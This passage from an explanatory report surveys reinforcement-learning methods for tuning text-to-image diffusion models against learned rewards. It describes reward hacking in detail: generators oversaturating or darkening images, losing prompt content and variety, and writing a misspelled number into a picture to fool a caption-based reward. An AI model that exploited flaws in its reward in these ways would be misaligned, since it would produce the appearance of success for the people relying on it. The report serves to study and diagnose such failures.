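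Their alternative, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step the program has the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The "decision" is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next, and the reward arrives only after the last one. The sampler adds a little Gaussian noise at each step, so the program can calculate exactly how probable each decision was, even though it can't do so for the finished picture. DDPO then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

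$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the finished picture. Each term is the change in the weights that would make one decision more likely, multiplied by the score of the picture that decision led to. If one path ends in a picture scoring 0.9 and another in a picture scoring 0.1, training reinforces the decisions along the first path nine times as strongly.

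After one update, the batch is slightly out of date because an older version of the network generated it. To reuse the batch, the program multiplies each term by the ratio of the decision's new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to keep any single batch from changing the network much.

Black and colleagues found that DDPO reached higher values than reward-weighted regression on all three of their rewards, including the aesthetic score, for the same number of scored images. DDPO needs only a numerical score for each image, so they could even use file size. The generator learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what was left when small files were rewarded, and to add fine noise and sharp edges, which are hard to compress, when large files were rewarded. Clark and colleagues pushed the large-file reward further, with a different training method, and got an octopus with more than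 eight arms, because the reward did not include anything to keep the number of arms correct.

DDPO can also reinforce only the images that the generator happens to produce. The starting model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", for instance, so Black and colleagues reasoned that its results on this prompt could improve only through training on easier prompts. They highlighted the danger of training too far but chose not to study it.

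### Scoring images against their siblings

Some prompts allow higher scores than others, so a score of 0.3 might be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training, handles this by comparing the scores of pictures generated for the same prompt. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to flow matching. More than 200 papers had followed by the time Liu, He and Li (2026) surveyed the field in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*.

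The program draws a group of $G$ images for one prompt and converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

When an image's reward is above the group's average, its advantage is positive and training makes every step that produced it more likely. Training makes the steps less likely when the reward is below average and the advantage is negative. The method keeps the ratio and clipping from DDPO and usually adds a KL penalty.

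An ordinary flow-matching model always follows the same path from a given starting noise to the same picture, so training has no alternative decisions to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step and correct the model's direction so that the overall distribution of pictures at each noise level stays the same. With the added noise set to 0.1, the generator explored too little and the reward improved slowly. Learning was fastest at about 0.7, while far larger amounts ruined the pictures, so the reward was zero and training failed.

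Training also worked with less polished pictures. Cutting the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10 made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. In this setup, the KL penalty at each step is the squared difference between the directions that the tuned and reference networks predict, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level.

### When tiny differences look large

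As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation makes the update as strong when images score almost the same as when their scores differ widely. Suppose four images of the same giraffe score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have exactly the same advantages.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this the illusory advantage and blame it for reward hacking. They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, in groups of eight images. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but the pictures collapsed into harsh oversaturation at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the pictures became unnaturally dark over time. The proposed mechanism is plausible. Almost every group contains a slightly darker picture, so if the reward model scores darker pictures slightly higher, the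 division turns that small difference into a full-strength push towards darkness in almost every group.

Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. The judge was the successor to UnifiedReward that reasons step by step. To separate the effect of comparing images from the effect of changing the judge, they also ran a version that converted the original UnifiedReward scores into win rates.

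| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| UnifiedReward win rate | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Pairwise judge's win rate | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |

UniGenBench is the same team's test of prompt following. It has 600 prompts, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks one to five requirements for each. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 sampled checks. Pairwise training improved most over training on UnifiedReward scores in written text, from 34.44 to 47.13, and logical reasoning, from 32.05 to 44.09. The training prompts came from the same automatic pipeline as the test prompts, so the smaller gain on GenEval is the better guide to how well the improvement generalizes.

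Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider spread of win rates, but that can't fully explain it, because their method also divides win rates by their standard deviation. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the formula turns these into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same advantages as before. Similarly, HPSv2's narrow range of scores can't by itself explain why it failed sooner than UnifiedReward, since multiplying every HPSv2 score by 100 would leave the generator's training unchanged.

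Win rates do limit outliers. If the fourth giraffe had scored 0.340 instead of 0.303, its advantage under ordinary GRPO would be 1.73, and the other three would be between −0.64 and −0.52. With win rates, its advantage stays at 1.34, so a picture that scores high because of a flaw in the judge has less influence. This may be why the darkening eased when the team switched from UnifiedReward's scores to its win rates. The team reads that result as proof that comparison is the key to stability, but the switch accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on the UniGenBench test, and the new judge accounts for the rest.

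Using pairs adds a moderate amount of time, since scoring a batch took 7 seconds per training step with them and 3 seconds without. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random lowered the UniGenBench result only to 67.92, so the method tolerates random mistakes. This doesn't show that it tolerates a consistent bias, which pushes training in the same direction in every group.

The table also shows that held-out scores can be misleading. Training on HPSv2 made the generator worse at following prompts, yet its PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic scores all rose.

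### One score for every step

GRPO gives every denoising step on a path the same advantage, although the early steps set the layout and the late ones fill in detail. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, measured how often this misleads. They compared the steps of two paths for the same prompt, using a separate model that can score unfinished pictures. The path with the lower final reward contained 37% of the steps that scored better, and the path with the higher final reward contained 44% of the steps that scored worse. Chance would give 50% for both, so the shared advantage is only a weak guide to which steps deserve credit. These rates are rough because the scoring model also makes errors.

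Suppose the highest-scoring picture in a group has lovely light and a crooked hand. GRPO makes the whole path that produced it more likely, including the steps that drew the hand. Over many groups, the effects of such accidents mostly cancel out because crooked hands also appear in low-scoring pictures, but features that regularly accompany high scores are reinforced. This is how the reward for prettiness in the invented example makes unfaithful pictures more common.

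Luo and colleagues reduce the problem by grouping neighbouring steps and treating each group as a single decision. With CLIP as the reward, their method raised FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.69 on GenEval, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.67. Other methods in the survey by Liu, He and Li estimate how much each step contributed to the reward. DenseGRPO estimates the finished picture after every step and credits each step with the resulting change in score. TreeGRPO branches several paths from the same half-finished picture, so any difference in their final scores must come from what happened after the branch. Both identify more accurately what raised the score, but this helps only to the extent that the score is right.

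### Following the reward's own gradient

A reward model such as HPSv2 is a neural network, so a program can calculate how its score would change if any pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Direct reward training uses the chain rule to carry that calculation back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. The generator therefore learns from how each pixel affects the score, whereas DDPO and GRPO use only the score of each picture.

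The difficulty is memory, because the calculation needs the intermediate values from every step. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate that Stable Diffusion would need about a terabyte. They halved this by training small add-on matrices (LoRA weights) instead of the full network, then reduced it to 15 gigabytes by recomputing most intermediate values when needed.

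The methods differ in how many steps they carry the gradient back through. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, stops denoising at a random late step, estimates the finished picture in one jump, and works back through that jump alone. Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, finishes the picture and works back through all 50 steps or only the last few. Training through only the last step raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.347, while training through all 50 raised it only to 0.303. Clark and colleagues traced the worse result to gradients that grow uncontrollably over long chains of steps.

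By contrast, Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, AlignProp, earned a higher reward when it worked back through a random number of steps, up to 50, than when it used only the last step. The average HPSv2 rewards were 3.30 and 2.91 on the scale they used. They didn't use the full chain every time because doing so made the generator collapse within two passes over the training prompts, drawing the same image whatever the prompt.

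### Do gradients make hacking easier?

A method with access to the reward model's gradient seems likely to exploit that model more easily. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) warns that directly optimising an imperfect reward model can be risky.

Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT, which trains on the reward's gradients, maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Prabhudesai and colleagues, who also used the reward's gradients, needed 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 reward that took DDPO about 23 hours on the same hardware. If the reward has a flaw, a developer using these methods will reach it much sooner and have less time to notice.

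Gradients can also produce changes that random sampling rarely would. Clark and colleagues deliberately trained a generator so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals kept their own shapes but acquired cat-like textures, because the classifier relied heavily on texture. DDPO could learn the same change only if some of its samples already had slightly cat-like fur.

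But hacking doesn't require gradients. GRPO produced the oversaturated and darkened pictures in *Pref-GRPO* from scores alone, and a detector can reward a broken picture without supplying a gradient. And a higher score from gradients didn't always mean worse pictures. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on HPSv2, AlignProp reached a much higher reward than DDPO, and at that stage of training people also preferred its pictures, choosing them in 82.4% of comparisons for image quality and 63.6% for match to the prompt.

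The experiments on both sides compare methods after similar amounts of training, so they show that gradients make hacking faster but not whether gradients make it worse at a given score. Both kinds of method have the same ideal end point when they use the same reward and KL penalty. A fair test would stop each method at the same score, or at the same distance from the reference model, and then ask people which pictures are worse.

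In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator on CLIP's score alone and tracked other scores during training. After 200 steps, CLIP's score was up 3.40% and HPS had hardly moved, at −0.08%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.27% and HPS was down 2.78%. CLIP's score rose by a similar amount in each half of the run, but nearly all of the drop in HPS came in the second half, much as in the example with the rare wrecks.

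Their own explanation is that many methods minimise a constant minus the reward, which sets the same target for every prompt even though prompts differ in the highest score they allow. The constant can't be the cause, because it disappears from the gradient, but the underlying point is sound. When the pictures for an easy prompt are about as good as they can get, exploiting the judge's errors may be the only way left to raise their score, and nothing in the loss stops training at that point.

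### Learning from choices without a separate judge

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on people's choices. According to the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), DPO is attractive because reinforcement learning is unstable and computationally demanding, needs fresh samples at every update and several large models in memory, and can exploit flaws in the reward model.

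DPO starts from the formula for $p^*$ and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x, c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) calls this an implicit reward. Whenever tuning makes a picture more likely than it was under the reference model, the tuned generator behaves as if that picture had a higher reward. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(c)$ cancels. The predicted probability that a person chooses image $x_w$ over image $x_l$ becomes

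$$P(x_w \succ x_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w|c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l|c)}\right)$$

Training adjusts the generator until these predictions fit the choices that people made.

For diffusion models, nobody can compute the probability of a finished picture, so Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced, uses a substitute. It adds noise to both pictures and has the tuned and reference networks predict that noise. A smaller prediction error stands in for a higher probability. Writing $e$ for the squared error, the loss in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) is

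$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, T\, \omega\, \Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \big[e_\theta(x_w) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)\big] - \big[e_\theta(x_l) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of denoising steps and $\omega$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The loss falls when the tuned network improves more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one. Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL this way on comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, and human evaluators preferred the tuned model's images to the original's.

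The loss can fall even when the network gets worse at drawing the preferred picture. Suppose $\beta T \omega = 10$ and every error starts at 0.10, which gives a loss of 0.69. In one run, the error on the preferred picture falls to 0.02 and the error on the rejected picture stays at 0.10. Then $\Delta = -0.08$ and the loss drops to 0.37. In another run, the error on the preferred picture *rises* to 0.12 and the error on the rejected picture rises to 0.20, which again gives $\Delta = -0.08$ and a loss of 0.37.

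When both pictures in a pair become less likely, the lost probability goes to pictures outside the pair. Those pictures may be better or worse than either one, and the comparison contains no information about them.

Removing the reward model doesn't remove users' preferences from the data. If Pick-a-Pic's users chose a prettier picture over a more accurate one, Diffusion-DPO pushes the generator directly towards the prettier one. Unlike DDPO and GRPO, the basic form of Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed collection of pictures and generates no new ones, so it can't find strange pictures that a fixed reward model overrates. Its faults are therefore more likely to come from the choices in the data and from the loose loss.

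Several successors change how the generator learns from such data, but none corrects the taste in the data itself. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), D3PO uses a similar loss but takes its noisy pictures from the model's own denoising path instead of adding noise to finished ones. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists more. Diffusion-KTO learns from single pictures instead of pairs, DSPO reworks the loss to suit how diffusion models train, and another variant changes how often training uses each noise level.

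Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with DPO for flow models, including versions of DPO that keep generating new pictures during training, and Flow-GRPO won by a large margin. That result alone shows only that Flow-GRPO optimises the reward harder, which helps when the reward is reliable but brings out its flaws sooner when it isn't.

### How a habit spreads to other prompts

The formula for $p^*$ treats each prompt separately, but a real generator uses the same weights for all of them, so what it learns on one prompt appears on others. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, with HPSv2 as the reward. The tuned model applied the same colourful style to subjects unrelated to animals.

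The larger DRaFT runs suggest that the generator's new habits carry over much better to new prompts than to a different reward model, even when both reward models are CLIP models trained on human preferences. Training with HPSv2 as the reward on the HPSv2 dataset's own prompts raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077. Training on Pick-a-Pic's prompts with the same reward raised the score on the original test prompts by 0.064, so more than four-fifths of the gain carried over to unfamiliar prompts. Training with PickScore as the reward raised the HPSv2 score by only 0.018, less than a quarter as much. Some of that gap reflects legitimate differences in preference, since HPSv2 favours more colourful and less photographic pictures, and the rest is improvement that appears only in HPSv2 scores.

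A habit also spreads across the denoising process, because the same network runs at every step. This happens even with the version of DRaFT that uses the least compute, which calculates its gradient through the last step alone. When Clark and colleagues switched the tuned weights on for only part of the process, the picture changed substantially only if those weights ran for at least the last 10 to 20 of the 50 steps. Using them early mattered as well.

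This sharing can help. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the untuned model matched the request less than half the time, while a version trained on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score almost always did. But detail had usually raised the score in training, and the same version also produced rich, detailed pictures for some prompts that called for a simple drawing.

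## What happens when a generator is rewarded for beautiful images?

LAION's aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so training a generator on its score shows the effect of rewarding beauty alone. The first such experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now several generations old.

### From photographs to drawings

Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The original model's pictures looked naturalistic, while the tuned model produced artistic drawings of the same animals. The score comes from a predictor trained on human ratings, and most of the top-rated images in those ratings were artwork, so switching to drawings raised the score. The higher scores carried over well to 38 other animals and less well to 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and chairs.

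A drawing of a wolf is a fair answer to the prompt "wolf", so this change doesn't break any instruction. But the published pictures come from the last checkpoint before the model began to deteriorate, which Black and colleagues chose by inspecting the checkpoints by hand.

In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained for longer, scoring 128,000 images in each run. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 45 animal names as prompts. The model trained with DDPO, which had no KL penalty, eventually ignored the prompt and produced similar images for every animal.

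### What a KL penalty buys

Deng and colleagues compared DDPO with their own method, proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP), which includes a KL penalty. PRDP takes two pictures, $a$ and $b$, generated for the same prompt, and trains the generator towards

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(a|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(b|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b|c)} = \frac{r(a,c) - r(b,c)}{\beta}$$

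This is the relation behind DPO, except that a numerical score replaces a person's choice. Suppose picture $a$ scores one point more than picture $b$. With $\beta = 1$, the goal of training is to multiply the odds of $a$ over $b$ by 2.7, and with $\beta = 10$ by only 1.1. In practice, the program uses the probabilities of whole denoising paths and averages their logarithms over the steps, so its $\beta$ values aren't comparable with those in the earlier examples.

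The table gives the average scores that *PRDP* reports for the 45 training prompts. HPSv2 and PickScore played no part in the training.

| Generator | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

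DDPO's average of 9.52 is close to the top of the ten-point scale human raters used, but both held-out scores fell. The drop in PickScore is 1.66 points when multiplied by 100 to match the scores quoted earlier. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means people would choose the original model's picture 84% of the time.

With the strongest penalty, PRDP raised the aesthetic score 1.96 points above the original model's, about half of DDPO's gain, and both held-out scores ended slightly above where they started. PRDP with a weak penalty failed in much the same way as DDPO, so the penalty explains the recovery better than the change of method does. DDPO's additional two points or so may have been worthless, since its pictures no longer showed the right animal.

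Deng and colleagues conclude that the strongest penalty improved the images without worsening their match to the prompt. The scores support this only weakly, because HPSv2 and PickScore each combine visual appeal with fidelity to the prompt, so a gain in appeal can hide a worse match. The test was also easy, since each prompt named a single animal and had already appeared in training. A generator could do well on it and still get the number, position or colour of objects wrong when given a longer prompt.

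### Off the prompt, or all alike

The DDPO generator in this experiment ignored the prompt and produced pictures that all looked alike. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, call the first fault semantic collapse and the second diversity collapse. A generator can have either one alone. If it produces the same high-quality cat every time the prompt is "cat", it has only diversity collapse, whereas if it produces a different attractive landscape each time, it has only semantic collapse.

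Researchers check for lost prompt content with scores that compare the picture with the prompt, such as CLIPScore, ImageReward or HPSv2. To measure variety, they generate $n$ pictures and average the distance $d$ between every pair:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

LPIPS and DreamSim are two common measures of the visual distance between two pictures. LPIPS compares how an image-recognition network responds to each picture, while DreamSim compares features from a model trained on people's judgements of similarity. Identical pictures have a distance of zero.

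Average LPIPS depends on which pictures are compared. A generator that always draws the same cat for "cat" and the same frog for "frog" has no variety within a prompt, but its cat still differs from its frog. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore measure LPIPS both within prompts and across all pictures. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with 40 animal prompts. Their method, DAV, alternates between searching for varied, high-scoring pictures and training the generator to imitate them. The LPIPS figures below are averages across all pictures.

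| Generator | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |

DDPO and DRaFT lost both prompt content and variety, even though Lee and colleagues took their figures from the last checkpoint before collapse. DAV kept its ImageReward score while its variety fell by nearly a fifth, so an alignment score can hold steady even as the images become more alike. DDPO's ImageReward score varied widely across its three runs (standard deviation 1.01), so the small gap between DDPO and DRaFT is weak evidence that either method is better.

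An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows the opposite pattern. They limited each method's queries to the aesthetic predictor. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and their own method, SQDF, ended with similar variety, at 0.47 and 0.49 on LPIPS. But their average ImageReward scores were −1.35 and 1.14, so only the reinforcement-learning images had stopped matching the prompt. The difference in variety was somewhat larger on DreamSim, at 0.44 against 0.53, and the reinforcement-learning results again differed widely between runs.

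In the same experiment, the aesthetic score revealed little about either fault. SQDF scored 7.87, and SEIKO, an older method that trains on the gradient of a learned stand-in for the predictor, scored 7.80. Yet SEIKO's ImageReward score was −1.69, and its DreamSim variety was 0.24, less than half of SQDF's 0.53.

Rewards that take the prompt into account can also reduce variety. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* shows six pictures for "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", first from Stable Diffusion XL and then from a version trained on PickScore. The tuned model's pictures scored highly, but they lost the original's variation in pose and background.

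To measure such losses, the study generated 50 pictures for each of 40 complex prompts and compared them with the original model's pictures. Standard comparisons of this kind have a drawback. If every picture becomes a cartoon, the tuned set differs from the original even when its pictures are as varied as before. The study therefore also compares only how widely each set is spread:

$$\mathrm{SCD} = \sum_i (\lambda_i - \lambda_i')^2$$

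Here $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i'$ are the variances of the two sets along their main directions in a network's feature space. Suppose the original set has variances of 4 and 1. A cartoon version with the same variances gets a distance of 0, while one with variances of 1 and 0.25 gets about 9.6. By this measure too, the unrestrained tuned models produced less varied images than the original models.

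### The "AI look"

Released generators from 2024 and 2025 rarely ignored the prompt as badly as the overtrained DDPO model, but many had a recognisable glossy look. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe "overly smooth skin" and "oily facial sheens" in pictures from GPT-Image-1, Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 Pro, even for simple prompts. *PortraitGen* (June 2026) still listed oily, over-smoothed skin in FLUX and Qwen-Image as a problem to solve.

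Ye and colleagues partly blame preference rewards for the lack of realism in generated images. A candid snapshot can be realistic and still score badly because it isn't attractive, which pushes training towards artistic or anime styles. They also report that HPSv2 favours reddish pictures and PickScore purple ones.

In a test of realism, several vision-language models chose the more realistic picture in thousands of random pairings, some of which included real photographs. A generator whose pictures were indistinguishable from photographs would win half of its pairings against them. FLUX.1-dev had one of the highest HPSv3 preference scores in the comparison, 13.58, but beat real photographs only 12.6% of the time. Bagel and SRPO both scored 12.43, yet Bagel beat photographs 5.5% of the time and SRPO 40.7%. A high preference score is therefore weak evidence that a picture looks real.

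That doesn't prove preference tuning caused the gloss. Qwen-Image had the lowest HPSv3 score in the comparison, 8.15, but its win rate against photographs was still only 18.3%. Developers can also introduce a polished style earlier by selecting training images with an aesthetic predictor, as LAION did for the first Stable Diffusion model. A preference reward can even push style in the other direction, as it did when Ban and colleagues' tuned generator made a storybook illustration look almost like a photograph.

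Further training can remove much of the gloss, which suggests that the network is able to draw without it. Ye and colleagues started from FLUX.1-dev and rewarded it for pictures that two detectors of AI-generated images classified as real. One detects visible signs such as greasy skin, and the other detects subtler traces such as unusual noise patterns. A third reward kept the pictures faithful to the prompt. The win rate against photographs rose from 12.6% to 43.4%, and to 50.2% when a language model also rewrote the prompts. The language model learned to add small imperfections and phrases such as "shot on iPhone" to the prompts.

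Detectors are also imperfect, so a generator could learn to fool one without making pictures that look more real to people. Ye and colleagues partly checked for this with a detector left out of training. The average probability it assigned to a picture being real rose from 14.9% to 31.7%, a clear gain, but it still rated most pictures as artificial. The win rates also come from models, so they don't show that people would mistake half of these pictures for photographs.

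The version with rewritten prompts looked the most realistic, but its HPSv3 score was 11.11, well below FLUX.1-dev's 13.58. A developer choosing between them by preference score would pick FLUX.1-dev, whose images are glossier.

*PortraitGen* points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the generator itself makes every picture in a comparison group. Training therefore never includes a real photograph and can only favour the least artificial of several artificial faces. The paper adds example images to the training, along with a reward that penalises oily skin and other signs of AI generation.

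### Would people rather have the prettier picture?

One could object that none of this is a failure, because users may like it. Someone who types "wolf" may be delighted with a dramatic drawing, and may not mind if a prettier picture leaves out a detail. If people choose such pictures when they see the alternatives, the tuned generator is serving them well.

People preferred Stable Diffusion XL after Diffusion-DPO training to the original, which supports this view. LAION's predictor also did well on HPD v2, but it failed on Pick-a-Pic, where users chose between pictures for their own prompts. Users with a particular picture in mind evidently wanted something other than beauty as the predictor scores it, though they may also have judged beauty differently.

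A single overall vote can't show whether people preferred an image for its looks or for its match to the prompt, so it helps to ask about each separately. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared two generators trained on HPSv2, and the one that raised the score further won by a wider margin on looks than on match to the prompt. In Kim and colleagues' test, training improved the match to the prompt but made the images look worse.

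*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* collected more than 1,500 votes from 36 people on quality, variety and match to the prompt. The participants compared fully tuned generators with a blend that uses the original model for the early denoising steps and gradually switches to the tuned one. The blend won clearly on variety and quality, and matched the prompt no worse. So full tuning had gone further than people wanted, even for image quality. However, the participants compared sets of nine pictures, and the sameness within a set may have lowered their opinion of its quality. The study also didn't ask them to compare the tuned generators with the originals.

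In the same study, the fully tuned models consistently had lower automatic (CLIP) scores than the originals, partly because they drew cartoonish, dreamy pictures for prompts that contained the word "photo". Unlike a prompt with only the word "wolf", these prompts specified a style.

A prettier, less literal picture should count as a failure when it contradicts something the prompt specifies, but it may be a welcome interpretation when the prompt leaves the matter open. A better-looking picture doesn't have to be less accurate, since DAV raised the aesthetic score by more than two and a half points without lowering ImageReward. Loss of variety needs its own test, because a user who sees one picture can't tell that everyone else received nearly the same one.

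The conflict is sharpest when the user wants something that isn't pretty. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) had a language model add flaws or unpleasant qualities, such as bad lighting or clashing colours, to 300 ordinary image captions. They then compared pictures that followed the new prompts with conventional pictures made from the original captions. When one prompt specified a badly lit, noisy image, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that complied and 11.56 to the one that didn't, even though it scored both against that prompt. Optimising for such scores can pull images away from what the prompt requests. The faces that Mannering and colleagues optimised became attractive although the prompt said "unattractive".

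In this report's terms, this is a specification failure. Guo and colleagues don't regard it as a technical malfunction, because the reward models learned the general taste their developers chose to teach them. They trace part of it to how HPSv3's developers selected their data. Annotators had to agree closely with professional artists, and training used only pairs for which the annotators' verdict was more than 95% certain. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes cases where people's tastes differ. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23 on HPSv3, while typical polished AI images score between 10 and 15.

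Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow general taste by default, as long as it obeys users who explicitly ask for something else. They designed their prompts to conflict with general taste, so their results show how generators respond to requests for ugly pictures, but not how common those requests are.

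## What happens when a generator is rewarded for matching the prompt?

Rewarding generators only for beauty can make them ignore the prompt, because the reward doesn't depend on the prompt. Rewarding them for matching the prompt instead has made them much better at following it, but they can game this reward too.

### Comparing a description with the prompt

Black and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score, also tried a reward for prompt matching that needed no new human labels. A vision-language model, LLaVA, receives each generated picture with the question "what is happening in this image?" and writes a short description. A second program, BERTScore, compares that description with the prompt. It turns each word of both texts into a vector that reflects the word's meaning in context. The version they chose, called recall, finds the closest word in the description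 for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(p_i, d_j)$$

Here $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the vectors of the prompt's words and the $d_j$ are those of the description's words.

Suppose the prompt is "a bear washing dishes" and LLaVA's description is "a cartoon bear washing dishes at a sink". Every word of the prompt has a match, so the score is close to its maximum. Recall doesn't penalise the added words "cartoon" and "sink". The reward therefore constrains only what the prompt mentions, and only as far as LLaVA can recognise it.

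The training prompts combined 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The pictures matched these prompts much better as training progressed. This is clearer in the pictures than in the scores, because a small change in BERTScore can correspond to a large difference in relevance. The improvement also carried over to new animals and activities, such as "a capybara washing dishes" and "a duck taking an exam".

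Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the reward didn't specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The original training data probably show animals doing human activities more often in cartoons than in photographs, so a generator that learns to draw such scenes also draws more cartoons. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily and therefore give them higher scores.

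The first explanation requires no error in the judge. Suppose 20% of the generator's pictures for a prompt are cartoons, but cartoons make up 80% of the pictures that show the right activity. Training with even a perfect judge of the activity would then push the share of cartoons towards 80%. Under the second explanation, the reward is flawed. Comparing LLaVA's scores for a photograph and a cartoon of the same scene would help to tell the two explanations apart.

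A later experiment by McAllister and colleagues suggests a third possibility. They used a newer form of this reward, in which a vision-language model is asked whether the image matches the caption, and found that Flow-GRPO changed the style of the pictures. They attribute the change to noise in Flow-GRPO's updates, which alters the generator at random until the reward is high enough. The generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so a random change could affect all the pictures in the same way, but this doesn't explain why they would become cartoons in particular.

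### Eight turtles under the word "six"

Black and colleagues also trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. It learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One sample shows eight turtles beneath the lettering "sixx ttutttas".

This is a typographic attack, in which writing inside a picture misleads a model about what the picture shows. The reward was vulnerable because it compared a description of the picture with the prompt, and putting a word in the picture, even misspelled, was an easy way to get it into the description. As well as overlooking a wrong number, the reward favoured pictures with the lettering, so further training made them more common.

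A counting prompt was also the first to go wrong in a separate test, which used ImageReward as the reward. The four prompts were "a green colored rabbit", "a dog and a cat", "a dog on the moon" and "four wolves in the park". The pictures were still good after 20,000 scored images, but the aesthetic score for the wolves began to drop before 25,000. This is weak evidence that counting is especially vulnerable, because the test had only one prompt of each kind.

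### Rewards that follow a rule

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues did without the written description. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in separate runs on three rewards, the first of which uses GenEval's object detector. For a counting prompt, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\mathrm{gen}} - N_{\mathrm{ref}}|}{N_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

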